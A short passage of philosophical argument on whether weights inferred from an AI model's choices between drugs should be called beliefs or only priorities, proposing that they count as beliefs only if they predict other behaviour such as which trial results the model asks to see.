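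Judged only by its weights, a model choosing between drugs is closer to a heater with four sensors. Unlike a heater, it can argue and take in new evidence, among many other things, but these abilities are evidence of belief only if they involve the priority that guides its choices. So far, the evidence that they do is that models sometimes name what drives their choices, and some of those answers could be guesses.

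The objection is therefore a reason not to call these weights beliefs, at least for now, but they can still be called priorities, since a heater can have priorities too. Calling them beliefs would be justified only if weights estimated from drug choices also predicted other behaviour, such as which trial results the model asks to see first.
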